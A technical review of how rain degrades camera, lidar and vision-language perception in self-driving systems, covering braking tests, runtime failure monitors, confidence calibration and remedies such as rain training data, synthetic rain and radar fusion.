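The score for buses does not fit the idea that they are especially hard to recognise in rain, which is another reason to treat the 52% loss in the ACDC test with caution. The low scores for people and riders are more worrying, but they do not show how much performance was lost to rain, because small objects are difficult to outline in dry weather too and the data set has no dry images from the same streets. With only 100 labelled frames from four showers, a few unusual scenes could also shift the score of a rare class considerably.

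### Models that combine images and language

Vision-language models take in images and text and answer in text, and some developers want to use them for driving decisions. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models with more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about K-Radar recordings. The models received the camera image, along with lidar and radar data drawn as maps seen from above. The published comparison by weather covers only questions about whether a given sensor can observe an object fully, partly or not at all.

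GPT-5's accuracy was 39.6% in normal weather and 39.1% in rain. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 56.2% to 52.1%, and ReasonDrive, a model specialised in driving, fell from 40.8% to 32.3%. ReCogDrive, another driving model, rose from 33.8% to 37.6%.

GPT-5's small loss is not evidence of robustness, because its clear-weather score may have been close to chance. If each question offered the three levels as answers, guessing would score about 33%, only about six points lower. The rain percentages all fit a total of 399 questions, which would give a margin of error of about 5 points if the questions were independent. Many probably concern the same scenes, which would widen the margin, so Gemini's four-point fall could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped refine the questions and labels, which may have raised its scores.

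At least one row of the published table is wrong. Perception-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 have identical scores, between 7% and 14%, in all five kinds of weather. But Perception-R1 scored about 46% for each of the three sensors, which is impossible if it scored that low in every kind of weather.

Yan and colleagues state that accuracy on such questions does not by itself measure how well a model would plan in a closed loop. The questions are also unusual in that a model can correctly answer that a camera can't see a pedestrian, whereas a detector would have missed the pedestrian.

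### Emergency braking in production cars

AAA tested four popular crossovers in 2021, and the results are still useful because they cover complete cars that people could buy. To simulate rain, a pump in the boot sprayed water onto the windscreen from a nozzle above it. When the cars approached a stationary vehicle in their lane, they hit it in 17% of the runs at 40 km/h and 33% of those at 56 km/h. In the lane-keeping tests, they crossed the lane marking in 69% of the runs with simulated rain.

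According to AAA's *Rained Out*, a press release on the tests, the water did not reach the road or the tyres, so longer braking on a wet surface cannot explain the collisions. The camera behind the windscreen probably detected the obstacle late or not at all. A general failure to brake for stationary vehicles is unlikely, because no run at either speed ended in a collision when the windscreen was covered in insects and dirt. The systems gave the driver no warning that their view was impaired.

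The spray reproduced only some of the effects of rain, because it left the air between the car and the obstacle clear and would have left a radar behind the front bumper dry. Real rain could therefore reduce performance more, though a nozzle aimed at the windscreen may also deliver more water than an ordinary shower. AAA describes the simulated rain as moderate to heavy but gives no rainfall rate to compare with the other studies. The cars are now several model years old, so their results can't be taken as the failure rate of current cars.

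### Why do the figures range so widely?

| Study | Rain intensity | Task | Measure | Object class | Training data | Closed loop? | Result in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* | Natural, no rate given | Detection | mAP | Average of four classes | Clear daytime images | No | 19% to 35% lower |
| The same study, YOLO11m only | Natural, no rate given | Detection | Average precision | Cars; people; buses | Clear daytime images | No | 6%; 24%; 52% lower |
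| Mallak and Maalouf | "Light" or "moderate" | Steering and throttle | Successful 6.7-second runs | None | Dry scenes, in some cases plus general image features | Yes | 6.9% lower |
| Sun and colleagues | Simulated, several strengths | Segmentation | Mean overlap | Average of all classes | Clear daytime simulation | No | 35% lower |
| Sun and colleagues | Simulated, several strengths | Detection | mAP | Average of all classes | Clear daytime simulation | No | 12% lower |
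| Yang and colleagues | 57 to 76 mm/h | Segmentation | Mean overlap | Average of 18 classes | Mostly dry street scenes | No | Best score 62.4%, loss unknown |
| Yan and colleagues | Natural, no rate given | Questions about visibility | Accuracy | Any labelled object | Large general collections | No | GPT-5 1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 7% lower |
| AAA | Spray on the windscreen | Emergency braking | Runs that end in a collision | Stationary vehicle | Unknown | Yes | 17% at 40 km/h, 33% at 56 km/h |

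**Rain intensity** differs greatly between the table's rows, and most studies don't state it. Heavier rain should reduce performance more, but no study in the table publishes scores for one model at several known rain rates. Sun and colleagues simulated several rain intensities but pooled them. The table therefore can't show how much worse a model gets when rain increases from, say, 5 to 20 mm/h.

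The task alone can change the performance loss by a factor of three, as it did between segmentation and detection in the same simulated rain. A developer whose car depends on both tasks therefore cannot estimate the loss on one from the loss on the other.

The size of a reported loss depends on the measure used. AAA's 33% is the share of test runs that failed, while the 35% for DETR is a relative fall in a score that was already low. If AAA's cars avoided every collision without the spray, their success rate at the higher speed fell by a third with it, but their collisions rose from zero, an increase that can't be expressed as a percentage.

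Within any single model, the performance loss in rain varies most by object class, from 6% to 52% for YOLO11m. On a test set with many cars and few people, the overall loss will be small if all objects count equally and larger if the loss is averaged over classes, but neither average gives the loss for pedestrians.

**Training data** determines whether rain is new to a model. The five detectors learned driving scenes only from clear images. GPT-5 and BLIP-2 learned from huge image collections that almost certainly include rain, and the systems in AAA's production cars were probably trained on rain images too.

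Finally, a **closed loop** can make the loss smaller or larger. If a detector misses a car in one frame and finds it in the next, mAP falls, but the vehicle may still brake in time. If a steering error moves the vehicle towards the edge of the lane, the next image is less like the training images, and the next error may be larger. A 6.7-second test may understate such errors because they have little time to build up.

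## Can a model tell that it is failing in rain?

A model can only partly detect that it is failing in rain. A runtime monitor is a component that checks the model in operation and warns when its output is unreliable. In simulated bad weather, the best monitors predicted every failure one second ahead but fewer three seconds ahead, and weaker monitors raised more false alarms than correct ones. Most monitors measure how unusual the input is, and an unusual input does not always lead to a wrong output.

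### Why an unnoticed loss is more dangerous

If the car's software registers that its detector is performing badly, the car can slow down, leave a larger gap or hand control to the driver. Otherwise, it keeps its dry-road speed. In the earlier braking example, slowing from 72 to 57 km/h was enough to avoid the collision on the wet road.

Missed objects are especially hard to notice because a detector that misses a pedestrian outputs no confidence score for that pedestrian. Taylor and colleagues write that a miss "leaves no trace at run time". A false detection at least produces a box that another component can check.

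A model's confidence scores may also stop matching how often it is correct in rain. Developers often correct the scores with temperature scaling, which converts a probability p into its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides that by a number T and converts the result back. With T = 2, a stated probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Developers choose T so that the probabilities match the outcomes in their calibration data. If those data cover only dry conditions, the chosen T may not correct the scores in rain. The network also computes a score for frames shot through a wet lens, even though its training never penalised overconfidence on such frames.

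Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tested whether low confidence reveals unfamiliar conditions. They drove a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car, in darkness, with blurred images, with disturbed steering and throttle commands, and with processing delays. The safety predictor's confidence separated frames from these conditions from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. However, the YOLO detectors tested on real rain stayed about as well calibrated as before.

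### "It is raining" and "this output is wrong"

A monitor can recognise rain perfectly and still be a poor guide to when the model fails. Take 1,200 invented clips recorded in rain:

| | Clips | Model fails | Model works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |
| Heavy rain | 200 | 40 | 160 |

A monitor that raises an alarm in all rain catches all 80 failures but stops the car needlessly in 1,120 clips. If its developers raise the threshold to permit light rain, the needless stops fall to 160, but the monitor misses half of the failures. The model fails five times as often in heavy rain as in light rain, but light rain is common enough to account for just as many failures. To avoid needless stops in light rain without missing the failures there, a monitor must distinguish good outputs from bad ones within light rain.

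Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared the two kinds of monitor, though they did not set out to study rain. They used LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from camera images, and counted a frame as a failure if the average position error of its lanes exceeded 0.5 m. A novelty score, which measures how far the network's internal features lie from those in the training data, separated failures from other frames with an AUROC of 0.73 at best. A monitor trained on examples of the network's errors reached 0.78 using the same kind of internal features, and 0.83 using only the mapped lanes. Unfamiliar inputs were therefore associated with errors, but the mapped lanes predicted failures better.

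These scores leave out some of the worst failures. Advani and colleagues excluded frames in which none of the drawn lanes matched a real one, because such frames have no position error to measure.

Another test used VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. A monitor that used the car's motion, driving command and planned path predicted large deviations from the recorded path with an AUROC of 0.92. A monitor with access to the planner's internal features reached 0.87. The first monitor might mainly learn that plans are less accurate at certain speeds or in turns. It could then do well in dry weather but give the same estimate in rain, because the speed and planned path may not change.

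### Image reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. One trained on dry images learns to rebuild dry scenes and usually rebuilds others less accurately. The monitor's score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built an early monitor of this kind, called SelfOracle. It works in four steps:

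1. Train the autoencoder on images from normal driving.
2. Fit a gamma distribution, a curve for positive and skewed values, to the reconstruction errors on those images.
3. Set the alarm threshold so that, under this curve, only a chosen share of normal cases exceeds it, for example 5%.
4. While the car drives, average the error over several frames and raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

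The researchers tested SelfOracle in a simulator on three networks that steer a car from camera images. They added rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle, and counted collisions and departures from the road as failures. With the 5% setting, the best-known version caught 405 of 526 failures (77%) but raised 1,027 false alarms in the changed conditions, so only 28% of its alarms there preceded a failure. With the 1% setting, it raised 619 false alarms and caught 56% of the failures.

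The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but the detailed results list a rate of 4.6% for that version and setting. The paper also combines the results for the weather conditions, so it gives no separate result for rain.

One of its illustrations shows how a failure in light rain can go undetected. During one lap, the car no longer followed the centre of the road, but the reconstruction error rose only moderately and stayed below the threshold. The error crossed the threshold only in heavy rain at night, when the car left the road.

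The score can also miss a small but important change because it averages over the whole image. A pedestrian who covers 20 by 50 pixels occupies about 0.05% of a 1,920-by-1,080 frame. If one drop on the lens hides that pedestrian, the average error hardly changes. Water that blurs the image might even lower the score, since a smooth image has less detail to rebuild.

The method also uses no information about the network that drives the car. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested SelfOracle on deliberately faulty driving networks in sunny weather. It caught only 57% of their failures on average, because the images were normal.

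### Disagreement between several trained models

Developers can train the same network several times from different random starting points, creating a deep ensemble, and compare the outputs. The copies have learned similar answers for familiar images but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, so the spread of their outputs serves as the alarm score. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less computation, runs one network repeatedly and switches off random parts of it each time.

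Grewal and colleagues trained a small steering network on sunny images and tested both methods in the same simulator as SelfOracle. Their moderate-weather set contains ten laps each in rain, fog and snow. The results below also include ThirdEye, a monitor that examines which parts of an image the network relies on.

| Monitor | Failures caught 1 s ahead | Failures caught 3 s ahead | Correct alarms at 1 s | Correct alarms at 3 s |
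|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 100% | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 70% | 100% | 72% |
| SelfOracle | 98% | 62% | 51% | 33% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 100% | 63% | 31% | 21% |
| ThirdEye | 87% | 62% | 13% | 10% |

The later warnings are easier to give but less useful. At 30 mph (48 km/h), the simulated car covered about 13 m in one second. With the friction coefficients used earlier, it would need 13 m to stop on a dry road and 23 m on a wet one. A warning one second ahead would therefore come too late for a full stop in rain, while a warning three seconds ahead would leave 40 m.

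There is some doubt about the low numbers of false alarms because the paper says in one place that they were counted in sunny simulations, and in another that precision was measured in anomalous conditions. If false alarms were counted only in sunshine, a monitor that raised an alarm during every second of rain would have had a perfect score. The experiment would then show that ensembles recognise bad weather, but not that they distinguish safe driving in rain from unsafe driving. Grewal and colleagues also reported each monitor at the threshold that worked best on the test simulations, which makes the results look better than a developer could expect with a threshold fixed in advance.

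An ensemble can miss a failure when all its networks make the same mistake. If water hides a pedestrian, every network may detect nothing, so there is no disagreement to flag the error. The networks were also trained on the same dry-weather data, so they can all have learned the same wrong shortcut. Patel and Jung tested a lidar detector made of four networks, and in real rain it accepted wrong detections at nearly twice its clear-weather rate.

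Ensembles take little computation only if the network is small. On an ordinary processor, five copies of the steering network took 2.5 milliseconds per image and fifty took 17.7. Fifty copies of a large detector would take far more. In the moderate weather set, fifty networks did only slightly better than five.

### Gradient-based shift scores

A network learns by calculating a gradient, which describes how small changes to its internal values would change its error. A large gradient on a new input suggests that the network would have to change a lot to fit it. Calculating the error normally requires the correct answer, which is not available while the car is driving.

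De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, avoid this problem for models that predict where other road users will go. They split the five seconds of motion that the car has already observed into two halves. An added network forecasts the second half from the first, and the monitor can check the forecast immediately because the second half has already happened. If L is the forecasting error and h is the input to the added network's last layer, the score is

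S = ‖∇_h L‖

or the length of the gradient of L with respect to h. The original prediction model stays unchanged.

On the Shifts data from Yandex, which include rain, the score separated shifted scenes from familiar ones with an AUROC of 71.0%. The best earlier method reached 56.8%, and the baselines published with the data scored between 51% and 53%, whether they used one network or five. The forecasting error L alone reached 51%, so the improvement comes from the gradient.

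An AUROC of 71% is still modest for an alarm. If the scores of familiar and shifted scenes follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar scenes would catch only about 19% of shifted ones.

The result is weak evidence about rain. It pools rain with snow, sleet and new cities. Most shifted test scenes in the standard partition are dry, so the score could reach 71% mostly by detecting unfamiliar cities. Rain also affects the score only through the tracked objects. If the detector never detects a pedestrian, there is no track to forecast and no gradient to measure.

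The score doesn't reliably move in the same direction for unfamiliar manoeuvres either. On Argoverse, another set of recorded traffic, they often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training on the reduced data did not converge properly. An alarm triggered by large gradients would miss such cases.

A method that scores poorly at recognising shift can still help recognise errors. In *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*, Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021) describe their entry to a competition based on the same data, a prediction model that also outputs its uncertainty. Scenes with higher uncertainty tended to have larger prediction errors. This relation matters more for deciding when to slow down than whether the scene comes from a new city or a wet day. Pustynnikov and Eremeev give no separate result for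 rain.

### Predicting missed objects

Some monitors are trained on a detector's mistakes, an approach called introspection. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, ran a trained detector on labelled images and marked each frame in which it missed at least one object. They trained a small network to predict this mark from the detector's internal features at four depths. This approach can address misses, which have no confidence score, because the features exist whether or not the detector reports a box.

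On BDD100K, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.80 for a DETR detector and 0.72 for Faster R-CNN. It failed to flag 13% of the frames in which DETR missed an object and 3% of those in which Faster R-CNN did, but the published scores imply that about 31% of the alarms for Faster R-CNN were false. A monitor based only on the detector's confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.80 for DETR and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, so using the internal features improved the ranking only slightly.

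A missed parked car far away counts the same as a missed pedestrian in front of the bumper. On a busy street, a detector may miss something in most frames, and a car that slowed for every such frame would hardly move. BDD100K's training data includes rain, and Keser and Knoll do not report results by weather, so their experiment does not show what happens when neither the detector nor its monitor was trained on rain. A monitor trained on mistakes made in dry weather can degrade under the same distribution shift as the model it monitors.

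### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

After a shower, an operator may have thousands of recorded detections and no labels. The simplest way to estimate their accuracy is to average the probabilities the detector assigned to them. If a detector outputs 1,000 boxes with an average probability of 0.86, the operator would expect about 860 of them to be right.

This estimate is only as good as the calibration. By the triangle inequality,

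|average confidence − accuracy| ≤ ECE

because errors in different bins can cancel out but cannot add up to more than their weighted sum. With a calibration error of 0.10, the true accuracy of the 1,000 boxes lies between 76% and 96%. The operator doesn't know the calibration error in rain, however, and needs labels to measure it. The estimate also says nothing about missed road users, because they have no boxes to average.

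Some methods estimate new class frequencies from the model's outputs by assuming that only those frequencies have changed, but a wet lens also changes how each class looks. LanePerf, which Advani and colleagues describe as estimating lane-detection performance over segments of several frames, can follow a gradual decline but does not identify the individual frame in which the detector fails.

Calibrated probabilities can also replace separate thresholds for each kind of weather. Taylor and colleagues found that thresholds chosen separately for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the average share of missed objects below 20% in each. But a car needs to know the weather to select the right threshold, and their weather estimators could not reliably identify fog from camera images. They therefore propose to judge each box by its probability p of being a real object. Dropping the box has an expected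 cost of λp and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p, where λ is again the number of false alarms that one miss is worth. The car should keep the box if λp ≥ 1 − p, or

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the car keeps every box with a probability p of at least 9%. The rule needs no weather label, but p must remain accurate in rain, and the rule cannot recover an object if the detector produced no box for it.

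### Safety predictors under shift

Mao and colleagues (2025) tested safety predictors in three settings: a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and physical DonkeyCars. Some of the predictors first forecast the coming images, then predict safety from them. Small forecasting errors accumulate, so these predictors use increasingly unfamiliar images even if the weather stays the same.

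To correct for this, the researchers adjust the safety judgement during operation, without labels, to favour low-entropy predictions, meaning those close to 0 or 1. They report high accuracy and substantially fewer unsafe cases labelled as safe under distribution shift. In rain, the method does not help if the predictor confidently labels a short gap on a wet road as safe, because it would only make that prediction more confident.

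They also use conformal calibration, which derives a margin of error for the stated probabilities from separate calibration data. The usual guarantee holds only if the calibration cases and the new cases are interchangeable, as if drawn at random from one pool. Taylor and colleagues point out that persistent weather breaks this condition, because a car in a shower receives one rainy frame after another rather than a random mixture of wet and dry ones.

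The DonkeyCar study of May 2026 tries to repair the probabilities when conditions change. Its predictor receives a single image and estimates whether the car will still be close enough to the centre of the track up to 50 frames later. Mao and colleagues first average its predictions over the image and eight slightly altered copies. They then apply temperature scaling with a temperature that rises as conditions become less familiar:

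T_eff = T_k · exp(w_ρ ρ + w_δ δ)

T_k is the temperature for a forecast k frames ahead in normal conditions. The score ρ comes from the image reconstruction error, and δ measures unusual motion and steering. The weights w_ρ and w_δ determine how strongly each score affects the effective temperature, T_eff. If T_eff rises from 1 to 3, a predicted probability of 0.95 falls to 0.73. With a threshold of 0.8, that drop would make the car switch to its fallback controller.

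The researchers fitted the weights on artificially altered data and tested them on 22,253 frames from real runs with other kinds of disturbance. The calibration errors, averaged over forecasts from 5 to 50 frames, were:

| Condition | No correction | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.365 | 0.266 | 0.165 |
| Blur | 0.221 | 0.136 | 0.098 |
| Disturbed steering and throttle | 0.251 | 0.152 | 0.076 |
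| Delay | 0.259 | 0.181 | 0.127 |
| Average | 0.274 | 0.184 | 0.116 |

The average error was 37% lower than with the best earlier method, and close to the 0.121 that the new method achieved in normal conditions. The image score ρ accounted for most of the improvement, and adding the motion score δ made no significant difference. Even steering faults and delays led to unusual images, because they soon pushed the car off course.

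A predictor can become better calibrated without getting better at detecting hazards. In darkness, 63% of the frames were safe. A predictor that gave every frame a 0.63 probability of being safe would have almost no calibration error, but it could not distinguish hazards from safe frames. The original predictor did little better in darkness, with an AUROC of only 0.55 for forecasts 50 frames ahead. Lowering its confidence is still useful because the car can react to the uncertainty, but the car will often react when nothing is wrong.

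### Would the repair work in rain?

The DonkeyCar study did not test rain. The artificial image changes used to fit the weights included fog and frost but not raindrops, and the car drove on a dry indoor track. Mao and colleagues state two assumptions under which the repair should carry over to a new disturbance, but do not claim to have verified them exactly.

First, ρ and δ must never fall as the disturbance becomes stronger. They could fall in heavy rain if a film of water smoothed the image and made it easier to reconstruct. The scores also stop at 1, which ρ reaches when the reconstruction error is two standard deviations above its normal average. If moderate rain already reaches that limit, the correction cannot increase in violent rain.

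Second, the chance of staying safe must depend only on the original confidence and the two scores, not on the kind of disturbance. A dim image of a dry road and a slightly shiny image of a wet road could have the same scores and original confidence. The repair would then give both the same chance of staying safe, although the car needs much more distance to stop on the wet road.

The motion score might help once the tyres begin to slip, but a car travelling straight towards a stationary vehicle shows no unusual motion before it brakes. If the air is clear and the wet road changes only a few pixels, ρ also stays near zero. The predictor then still outputs the high probability it learned on dry roads.

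## Does training on rain, or adding sensors, remove the loss?

Training on rain and adding sensors can both reduce the loss, but no published test on real rain clearly shows that either removes it. Most gains on real rain are between one and seven points, while the detectors in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* lost 10 to 17 points of mAP. The larger gains in recent papers mostly come from tests on synthetic rain. Some detectors that combine lidar and radar score as high in rain as in normal weather, but their training and test data share recordings.

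### Recorded rain

The most direct remedy is to record in rain, label the recordings and train on them. In the Ithaca365 experiment, training on rainy instead of sunny images recovered 5.7 of the 7.5 points the network had lost in rain, although the gain was probably inflated because training and test images shared drives. It also lowered the score on sunny images from 57.3 to 46.6. Developers would normally add rainy images to their dry data instead of replacing it, which should lower the clear-weather score less.

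Recordings of driving in rain are especially valuable for safety predictors because the outcomes come from cars that braked on wet roads. But recordings in which something went wrong are as scarce in rain as in dry weather.

### Which training conditions help?

The closed-loop study by Mallak and Maalouf from February 2026 offers only indirect evidence, because none of the training sets it describes contained rain. One series of networks used BLIP-2 image features and learned from one, two or three dry environments. The table shows their success rates:

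| Training environments | Dry rural day | Rainy urban day | Snowy rural day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural day | 100% | 80.7% | 99.1% |
| Rural day and night | 98.3% | 78.7% | 99.4% |
| Rural day and night, urban day | 98.9% | 93.1% | 94.1% |

Adding night recordings made no clear difference in rain, but adding dry urban recordings raised the success rate in rain by 14 points. With the urban recordings added, the weather was the only part of the rain test that was new to the network. Much of the earlier loss therefore came from unfamiliar streets, and a developer may improve driving in rain by recording more dry days in the city where the car will operate. The success rate fell by about one point in the original environment and five in snow, which is roughly the margin of error for 100 runs.

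Mallak and Maalouf also recommend training on snowy winter roads if only one condition is likely to change at a time. A small network trained this way succeeded in 98% of runs after one change, compared with 65% for one trained in summer. However, the two networks faced different tests, because what counts as one change depends on the training environment. In the study's detailed results, the only environment one change from the snowy road differs only in having animals instead of cars. A rainy city street differs from the snowy road in three factors. After three changes, the snow-trained network succeeded in only 40% of runs and the summer-trained one in 36%.

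More data also helps less than it first appears to. Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 points from increasing recorded drives from 5 to 14, but the 5 drives were in spring and the 14 in summer. With summer drives only, the same increase raised the average success rate by 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%.

Features from large pre-trained image models helped far more. Using DINO, one such model, raised the average over all changed environments from 57.2% to 84.0%, but also increased computing time per image from 17 to about 40 milliseconds. However, the data used to pre-train these models probably included rain.

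### Synthetic rain

Software can add rain to dry images while keeping the labels, since the cars and pedestrians stay where they were. *A-BDD* (2024) does this with daytime images from BDD100K. Its variants include streaks, puddles, and wet streets with drops on the lens, each at five strengths. The researchers took a segmentation network trained on BDD100K, trained it further on one variant at a time, and tested it on real rain images from ACDC. The best variant, with fairly light streaks, raised the mean overlap from 50.7% to 52.1%.

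Even this small gain is uncertain. The researchers chose each network's best training stage by its score on the same ACDC rain images, so those images were no longer a held-out test. They also compared about 50 variants, including some made with another tool. If all 50 networks were equally good and chance moved their scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would score about 1.1 points above the average. Artificial sun glare raised the score to 51.1%, which suggests some of the improvement was unrelated to rain.

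Training on more realistic images may help more. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) describes earlier work by Rothmeier and colleagues, who generated whole driving scenes with the image generator Midjourney. Training on these scenes improved detection in real bad weather, whereas simple weather overlays helped little or did harm. *RealWeather* (2026) generates drops on the windscreen, wiper effects, splashes and reflections on wet roads, which simpler methods often render poorly. Its images scored highly for realism, but those scores do not measure how much training on the images would improve a detector.

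Synthetic rain can also lower a detector's score as much as real rain images do without causing the same errors. In *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026), a detector trained on clear German street scenes did about as badly in strong synthetic rain as on real rain images from ACDC. But the ACDC images also came from different roads and cameras, while the synthetic rain was added to scenes from the same data set as the training scenes. The synthetic rain alone therefore caused the whole drop, so it may have been harsher than the real rain.

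Readers should also check whether a "rainy" test set contains real rain. Many studies use two sets called Dusk Rainy and Night Rainy. According to *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026), the 3,501 images in Dusk Rainy and the 2,494 in Night Rainy were rendered from dry BDD100K recordings.

Training a safety predictor on dry-road recordings with rain drawn onto them could be dangerous. The outcomes still come from dry roads, so the predictor would learn that rain does not affect whether the car stops in time.

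### Adapting to rain data without labels

Recording rain is much cheaper than labelling it, so some methods use unlabelled rain images. Wu, Chi and colleagues combine two such methods in *UniDA3D* (2026), a detector that uses several cameras. The first method trains two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student:

1. The teacher detects objects in unlabelled rain images, and the software keeps only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.9.
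2. The student trains on labelled clear images and on the rain images with the teacher's boxes as labels.
3. After each step, the teacher's internal numbers θ_T move slightly towards the student's numbers θ_S:

θ_T ← αθ_T + (1 − α)θ_S

With α = 0.99, the teacher's weights move 1% of the way toward the student's at each update. This slow change keeps the teacher's labels stable. However, if rain hides a pedestrian from the teacher, it produces no box, and the student may learn to treat that pedestrian as background.

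The second method aligns the detector's internal features across clear and rainy images. An extra network learns to predict from an object's features whether it comes from a clear or a rainy image, and the detector learns to produce features that make this prediction impossible. Both methods add computation only during training, so the finished detector runs as fast as before.

In synthetic rain, UniDA3D reached an mAP of 39.6 with a small image network and 45.3 with a larger one. StreamPETR, the detector on which it builds, reached 28.2 and 34.3. A gain of 11 points is large, but there are several reasons not to expect it in real rain:

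- The training and test images contain rain from the same software, with the same ranges for the density, length and angle of the streaks.
- This software draws streaks but no wet roads or drops that stay on the lens.
- The unlabelled rain images are altered copies of the labelled clear images, so the detector trains on the same streets in both versions. A carmaker's rain recordings would usually show other streets.

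The supposedly clear training data also appear to include real rain. Wu and colleagues used all 28,130 samples of the nuScenes training set, which has rainy scenes. They could also have tested on real rain from nuScenes, and they acknowledge that their synthetic images may not capture the complexity of real conditions. They claim competitive results in clear weather, but their results tables cover only darkness, rain and haze.

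Gains in real rain have been much smaller. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) adapted a detector from clear street scenes to ACDC. The detector beat an earlier teacher-student method by 6.9 points at night and 6.4 in fog, but by only 1.3 in rain. The earlier method also used adaptation, so the gain over an unadapted detector may be larger.

An older test by Xu and colleagues also measured the effect in dry weather. Aligning the features of a lidar detector raised its average precision for vehicles in rainy Kirkland by 1.69 points, from 34.65 to 36.34, but lowered the score on Waymo's mostly dry Open Dataset by 1.52 points. If the scores are weighted by driving time, a car would have to spend almost half its time in rain for the method to raise the average.

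### Repairing the lidar data

Xu and colleagues found that vehicles in rainy Kirkland had too few lidar points, so they developed SPG (semantic point generation), which adds points before the detector runs. SPG divides space into small boxes called voxels and estimates the probability that each voxel near a recorded point belongs to a road user. If the probability exceeds 0.5, it can add a point there, labeled with that probability so the detector can distinguish generated points from measured ones. During training, which required no data from Kirkland, the researchers hid the points in 25% of the occupied voxels, and the network learned to fill the gaps.

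For PointPillars, the 2021 results were:

| Average precision | Mostly dry Open Dataset | Rainy Kirkland | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, without SPG | 57.27 | 34.65 | 22.62 |
| Vehicles, with SPG | 62.44 | 41.56 | 20.88 |
| Pedestrians, without SPG | 55.20 | 20.65 | 34.55 |
| Pedestrians, with SPG | 56.06 | 23.72 | 32.34 |

SPG raised the score for vehicles in rain by 6.9 points, or 31% of the original difference between rain and mostly dry weather. But it also raised the score in mostly dry weather by 5.2 points, so the difference shrank by only 1.7 points and the detector remained almost as sensitive to rain. For safety, the higher score in rain matters more than the smaller difference.

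Switching to PV-RCNN, a better but slower lidar detector, helped even more. It reached 55.16 for vehicles in rain without SPG and 58.31 with it. Combining the points from five consecutive frames raised PointPillars to 38.51, but this requires more memory and time. SPG added 13 milliseconds per frame to the 24 that PointPillars already needed.

Generated points are also only guesses. If rain removes every point on a distant pedestrian, SPG has almost no evidence that someone is there.

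### Adding radar and other sensors

Radar, lidar and cameras fail in different ways, so a detector that combines them (sensor fusion) can use whichever still works. *RAF*, from July 2026, adds a camera to L4DR and 3D-LRF, two detectors that combine lidar with radar, and tests them on K-Radar.

The weather label in K-Radar does not show whether the camera could see anything. In one rainy recording the lens may be almost dry, and in another it may be covered in water. The researchers therefore sorted the 58 sequences by image quality: 21 had clean images, 28 had partly blocked ones, and in 9 the whole image was blocked by rain, snow or fog. The table gives the average precision for sedans seen from above:

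| Detector | Normal weather | Rain | Clean image | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, no camera | 76.8 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, plain camera fusion | 79.8 | 79.1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, RAF | 82.0 | 82.6 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, no camera | 62.1 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, plain camera fusion | 67.2 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 65.5 | 30.8 |
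| 3D-LRF, RAF | 70.8 | 74.3 | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

Grouping results by weather would hide a serious weakness of plain camera fusion. Camera fusion raised 3D-LRF's score by 8.4 points in rain, probably because many images in the rain sequences were still usable, but lowered it by 8.0 points when the image was fully blocked.

RAF reduces the damage by estimating a reliability R between 0 and 1 for each part of the image. It then multiplies the camera features by

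α + (1 − α)R

with α = 0.2, so a completely unreliable part keeps 20% of its strength. With a fully blocked image, RAF did about as well as the same detector without a camera. L4DR without a camera also scored far lower in those sequences, so its lower score there cannot come from the camera. The lidar and radar data were probably worse too, or the traffic was more difficult.

Neither detector lost performance in rain compared with normal weather, even without a camera. This is encouraging, but the detectors had trained on the same showers and streets they were tested on, because of the leak in K-Radar's official split. The scores also cover only sedans, not pedestrians. The main comparison has no lidar-only detector, so it does not show how much radar contributed. Radar did not replace lidar, since adding lidar to CRN, a camera-radar detector, raised its score in rain from 40.0 to 67.1.

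Adding the camera slows processing. On the researchers' hardware, L4DR processed 5.4 frames per second without it and 4.2 with RAF. A car moving at 20 m/s would therefore travel 4.8 m between frames instead of 3.7 m. RAF's benefit in rain depends on the measure. When the boxes had to match in height as well, L4DR scored slightly lower with RAF (53.3) than without a camera (53.8).

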